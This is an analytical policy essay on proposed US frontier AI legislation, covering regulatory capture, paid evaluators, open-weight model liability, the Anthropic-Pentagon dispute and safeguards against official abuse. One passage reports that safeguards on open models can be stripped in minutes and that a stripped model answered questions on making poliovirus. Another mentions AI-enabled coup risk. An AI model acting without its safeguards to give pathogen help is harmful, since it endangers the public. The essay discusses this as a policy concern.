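Advocates of these bills want to shift some power over frontier AI from a few companies to the public. Critics predict that the power will end up with large developers or government officials instead. Developers might shape the rules to keep out competitors, or officials might use a safety law to punish companies they dislike. The rules could also drive out open-weight models, which people can use without permission from a company or a government.

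### Would the rules protect the biggest developers?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules that are supposed to restrain it. This can happen without bribery, because large companies can afford to send lawyers to every consultation and can accept an expensive rule if it hurts smaller rivals more. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

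The July FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this problem with its tiers, which depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over three years. Only about five companies would be in the top tier and need a licensed evaluator. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million a year in the middle tier and $20 million in the top one:

| Developer | AI spending per year | Compliance cost | Share of spending |
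|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside the middle tier | $333 million | $5 million | 1.5% |
| Just inside the top tier | $3.3 billion | $20 million | 0.6% |
| Ten times larger | $33 billion | $20 million | 0.06% |

The critics are right that the burden is heavier for smaller companies, but the effect is small. Relative to its spending, the smallest of these companies bears 25 times the burden of the largest. Its revenue might be only about $17 million a year, and $5 million would be a painful share of that, but investors who can put $333 million a year into AI can probably also pay for an auditor.

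Most start-ups would have no duties under the bills, because they build on other companies' models. The training run described earlier, which just reaches the computing threshold, would cost about $56 million at $2 per chip-hour. That price will fall as chips improve, and the threshold will then apply to smaller companies unless officials raise it.

Delays could reduce competition more than paperwork would. A company with only one model earns nothing from it while waiting for an evaluator to finish the tests, whereas Google can keep selling advertising. Of the three main bills, the MONITOR Act poses the greatest risk to competition because it makes every developer wait for approval. If qualified evaluators are scarce, the biggest developers may also hire them first.

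### What have the developers asked for?

Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047, which should have appealed to them if large developers wanted expensive rules to keep competitors out. In September 2026, however, OpenAI backed a House proposal to make leading developers admit outside evaluators, its first support for compulsory outside assessment, according to 财联社's *OpenAI支持美国国会两党AI安全法案 首次赞成强制引入第三方安全评估* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company that expects Congress to pass something has a reason to support a bill it can accept, especially one that would also have replaced several state laws.

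Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. In October its draft bill turned out to be easier on developers than the FRONTIER Act. Six weeks later, Amodei proposed principles for stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

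A compulsory wait would slow Anthropic along with everyone else, which doesn't look much like regulatory capture. But if every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead. The difference between 14 days and 60 also suggests how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its rivals are free to carry on. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading, although the price had been volatile.

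Obernolte and Trahan's June draft is also weak evidence against industry capture. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Their complaints may have been quite different, but industry would presumably have liked a bill it had written for itself.

### Who pays the evaluators?

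Capture is more likely in a bill's details than in its general purpose. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its own evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for a favourable finding, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract of an evaluator who reports bad news.

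There is good evidence from another industry that auditors' independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

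Congress could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Copying the repeat measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is.

The July FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their evaluators, but it would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether evaluators remain independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, who have no contract to lose but might hope for a much better-paid job at the company they are inspecting.

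### Can the developer of an open-weight model comply?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or switch off other people's copies. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Derek Slater (2026) complains that too many proposals assume that one company builds a product, distributes it and can govern what happens afterwards. He wants each company's duties to match what it knows and controls, but he doesn't want to exempt open models from regulation.

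One of his examples is a 2025 California law that requires operating system makers to ask for a user's age and pass an age range to apps. This is reasonable for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, and some have no central user accounts. After open-source developers objected, legislators exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

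The same exemption would be a poor fit for frontier models. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on training can afford to test the result, and a frontier model, unlike a volunteer's version of Linux, could help someone start an epidemic. But the principle behind the exemption is sound, and SB 1047 partly followed it by requiring a shutdown ability only for models under the developer's direct control.

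Liability is a harder question. Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) warned that SB 1047 could discourage developers from publishing weights because it focused on their liability instead of on how other people used the models. A developer that might have to pay for harm others cause with its model can avoid that risk by not publishing the weights. A month before the legislature passed the bill, the NTIA, a federal agency that advises on technology policy, recommended gathering more evidence before regulating open models.

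The SAFE AI Act draft raises the problem again by imposing liability for models' unintended actions, a provision Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Suppose a hospital downloads a model, trains it further and connects it to its network, and the model then deletes another hospital's records. The original developer didn't choose the extra training or the connection, so making it pay for everything would be unfair. Congress could limit the developer's liability to faults already in the published model, though courts might struggle to separate those from faults the hospital introduced.

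The draft's other main powers are easier to apply to open models. Government evaluators can test a model before anyone publishes it, and limits on how quickly models improve would apply during development. An emergency order is much less useful after publication, because it could stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not affect existing ones.

### A check on control, and a risk of its own

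Open weights protect people from both companies and governments. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 to comply with a government order, its customers lost the model whether or not they had done anything wrong. Nobody could have done that to a business running an open-weight model on its own computers. The protection has limits, because running a large model takes expensive hardware and only a few companies can train the best open ones. Publishing weights therefore spreads control over how people use AI more than over who develops it.

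If American law made it too risky to publish open models, many users would probably switch to Chinese models that American regulators had never tested. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) listed Meta's Llama 3 among the strongest open models, along with two Chinese models that it considered generally stronger. By October 2026, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* described Chinese labs as the global default for open weights. It proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection, for developers that meet certain conditions.

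That summer Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights and asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people noticed their absence, but Anthropic did not. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

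The main safety objection to publishing weights is that nobody can recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards, which sometimes takes only minutes, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. That doesn't show that the instructions would work or that they went beyond published science. In 2002, researchers described how they had made poliovirus from scratch.

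Testing open models before release is useful even though a criminal will use a modified version, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and find out what the model can do. If the results are alarming, the developer can still keep the weights private, which won't work once they have been released.

The Trump administration has taken the opposite approach, telling leading AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). This saves open developers some money, but it exempts the models that nobody can switch off after release, while the government still tests those that a company can.

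A better rule would impose strict requirements before publication and few afterwards. Its drawback is that a model that failed the test would remain under the control of the company that trained it, which supporters of open weights want to avoid. Developers might also challenge the rule in court. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and developers could argue that weights deserve the same protection. The case for weights is weaker, because programmers read one another's code to exchange ideas but can't read a list of billions of numbers in that way.

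### The government's disputes with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When it would not drop these two exceptions, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended to keep hostile suppliers out of military systems.

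Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for making the dispute public. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered a separate challenge, so Anthropic remained blacklisted under that law.

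Hegseth's complaint sounds a lot like the argument from legitimacy. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, yet they were deciding what the armed forces could do with an important technology. Anyone who objects when those executives release a risky model on their own authority needs to explain why that authority is enough to refuse the military.

The best explanation is that stopping a company from endangering strangers is different from making it help with something it considers wrong. Requiring a restaurant to pass a health inspection doesn't give the inspector the right to make it serve him dinner. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought AI from another developer. It would have a stronger case if only one company could make a system that the country needed for its defence, because that company's refusal could endanger the public.

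The Pentagon also had a reasonable point about who should set limits on surveillance, since a company's contract is a strange place for them. But "any lawful purpose" left those limits to laws that Congress mostly wrote before machines could easily read millions of people's messages. Congress could have settled the dispute by legislating directly on surveillance and weapons, so that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary would have made the final decision.

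The June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked much like an export control. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why such a restriction can apply to a company's own foreign employees. Checking every customer's nationality is slow and difficult, so a ban on foreigners can in practice shut down a model for Americans too.

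There is no public evidence that the order was revenge for the earlier dispute. But without published reasons, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was revenge or a response to a real security concern.

Anthropic's experience helps explain why its draft bill would require officials to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism that the company worries more about rules "against Anthropic" than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The criticism describes the draft fairly, but Anthropic has some reason for its fear.

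### What could officials do with an approval power?

If the MONITOR Act had been in force in February 2026 and Anthropic had been waiting for approval of a new model, officials could have pressed the company to drop its two exceptions without labeling it a supply-chain risk. They could have asked for another round of tests, left the application unprocessed and mentioned surveillance in a phone call. Anthropic would have struggled to prove to a judge that the delay was a punishment.

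The July FRONTIER Act protects better against quiet pressure from officials than the MONITOR Act does, because somebody has to sign an order and give reasons to stop a release. A firm deadline for decisions would reduce the pressure, but if a model could be released whenever officials missed the deadline, an understaffed office might let a dangerous one through.

A government could also block the public release of a powerful model on safety grounds while its own agencies kept using it. The danger to the public would then come partly from those agencies, and their exclusive access would make an AI-enabled coup easier. A law could reduce the danger by requiring someone outside the executive branch to supervise how agencies use any model withheld from the public.

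Making the regulator independent of the president would be difficult. The July FRONTIER Act puts a new under secretary in charge, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, with no Senate confirmation and no fixed term. A fixed term might not have helped much, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended protections that had shielded agency officials from removal. Protection against presidential control has to come mainly from procedures, courts and other institutions.

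### Which safeguards would help?

Developers would still face official pressure if the bills were rejected. The government blacklisted Anthropic and restricted Fable 5 when it had no frontier AI statute. A statute can restrict officials as well as companies.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A judge has to approve an order first | Orders based on a grudge or poor evidence | People keep using a dangerous model while the judge decides |
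| A judge reviews the order afterwards | Bad orders lasting for months | The company gives in before its case is heard |
| Orders expire | Officials never ending an emergency | Officials keep renewing the order |
| Officials report to Congress | Secret favours and lenient evaluators | A friendly majority ignores the reports |
| States can enforce their own laws | One idle or captured regulator leaving the public unprotected | Costs rise, and more officials can abuse their powers |
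| Several companies and institutions have access to powerful models | One group controlling the best AI | More people can misuse it or leak it |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company would usually have to wait six weeks for a court, which could give it slower protection than Anthropic received without the bill. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic less than a month after the government announced them. Congress could let the developer go to court immediately while keeping the order in force until a judge ruled. The public would lose little protection, and a small company would have less reason to give in to an unreasonable demand just to stay in business.

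The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want states to be able to go further than federal law. In her office's statement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. If a president's officials protected a favoured developer, California could still investigate it. But state enforcement does little to help a company that federal officials are treating unfairly, because California cannot cancel a federal order.

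Dispersed access helps guard against a company or government monopolising AI, but it is the hardest safeguard to combine with safety. Giving a model to several auditors and to both parties in Congress would give thieves many more chances to steal the weights. Auditors could instead test the model on the developer's servers, which would make theft harder, but they would then depend on the developer to keep it running.

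Employees can help when a company and its regulator have become too friendly. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have protected whistleblowers across the AI industry. The July FRONTIER Act dropped those protections, even though it would let any member of the public submit a confidential incident report. An engineer could tell the government that her employer had ignored a failed test, but unless another law protected her, she could lose her job for it.
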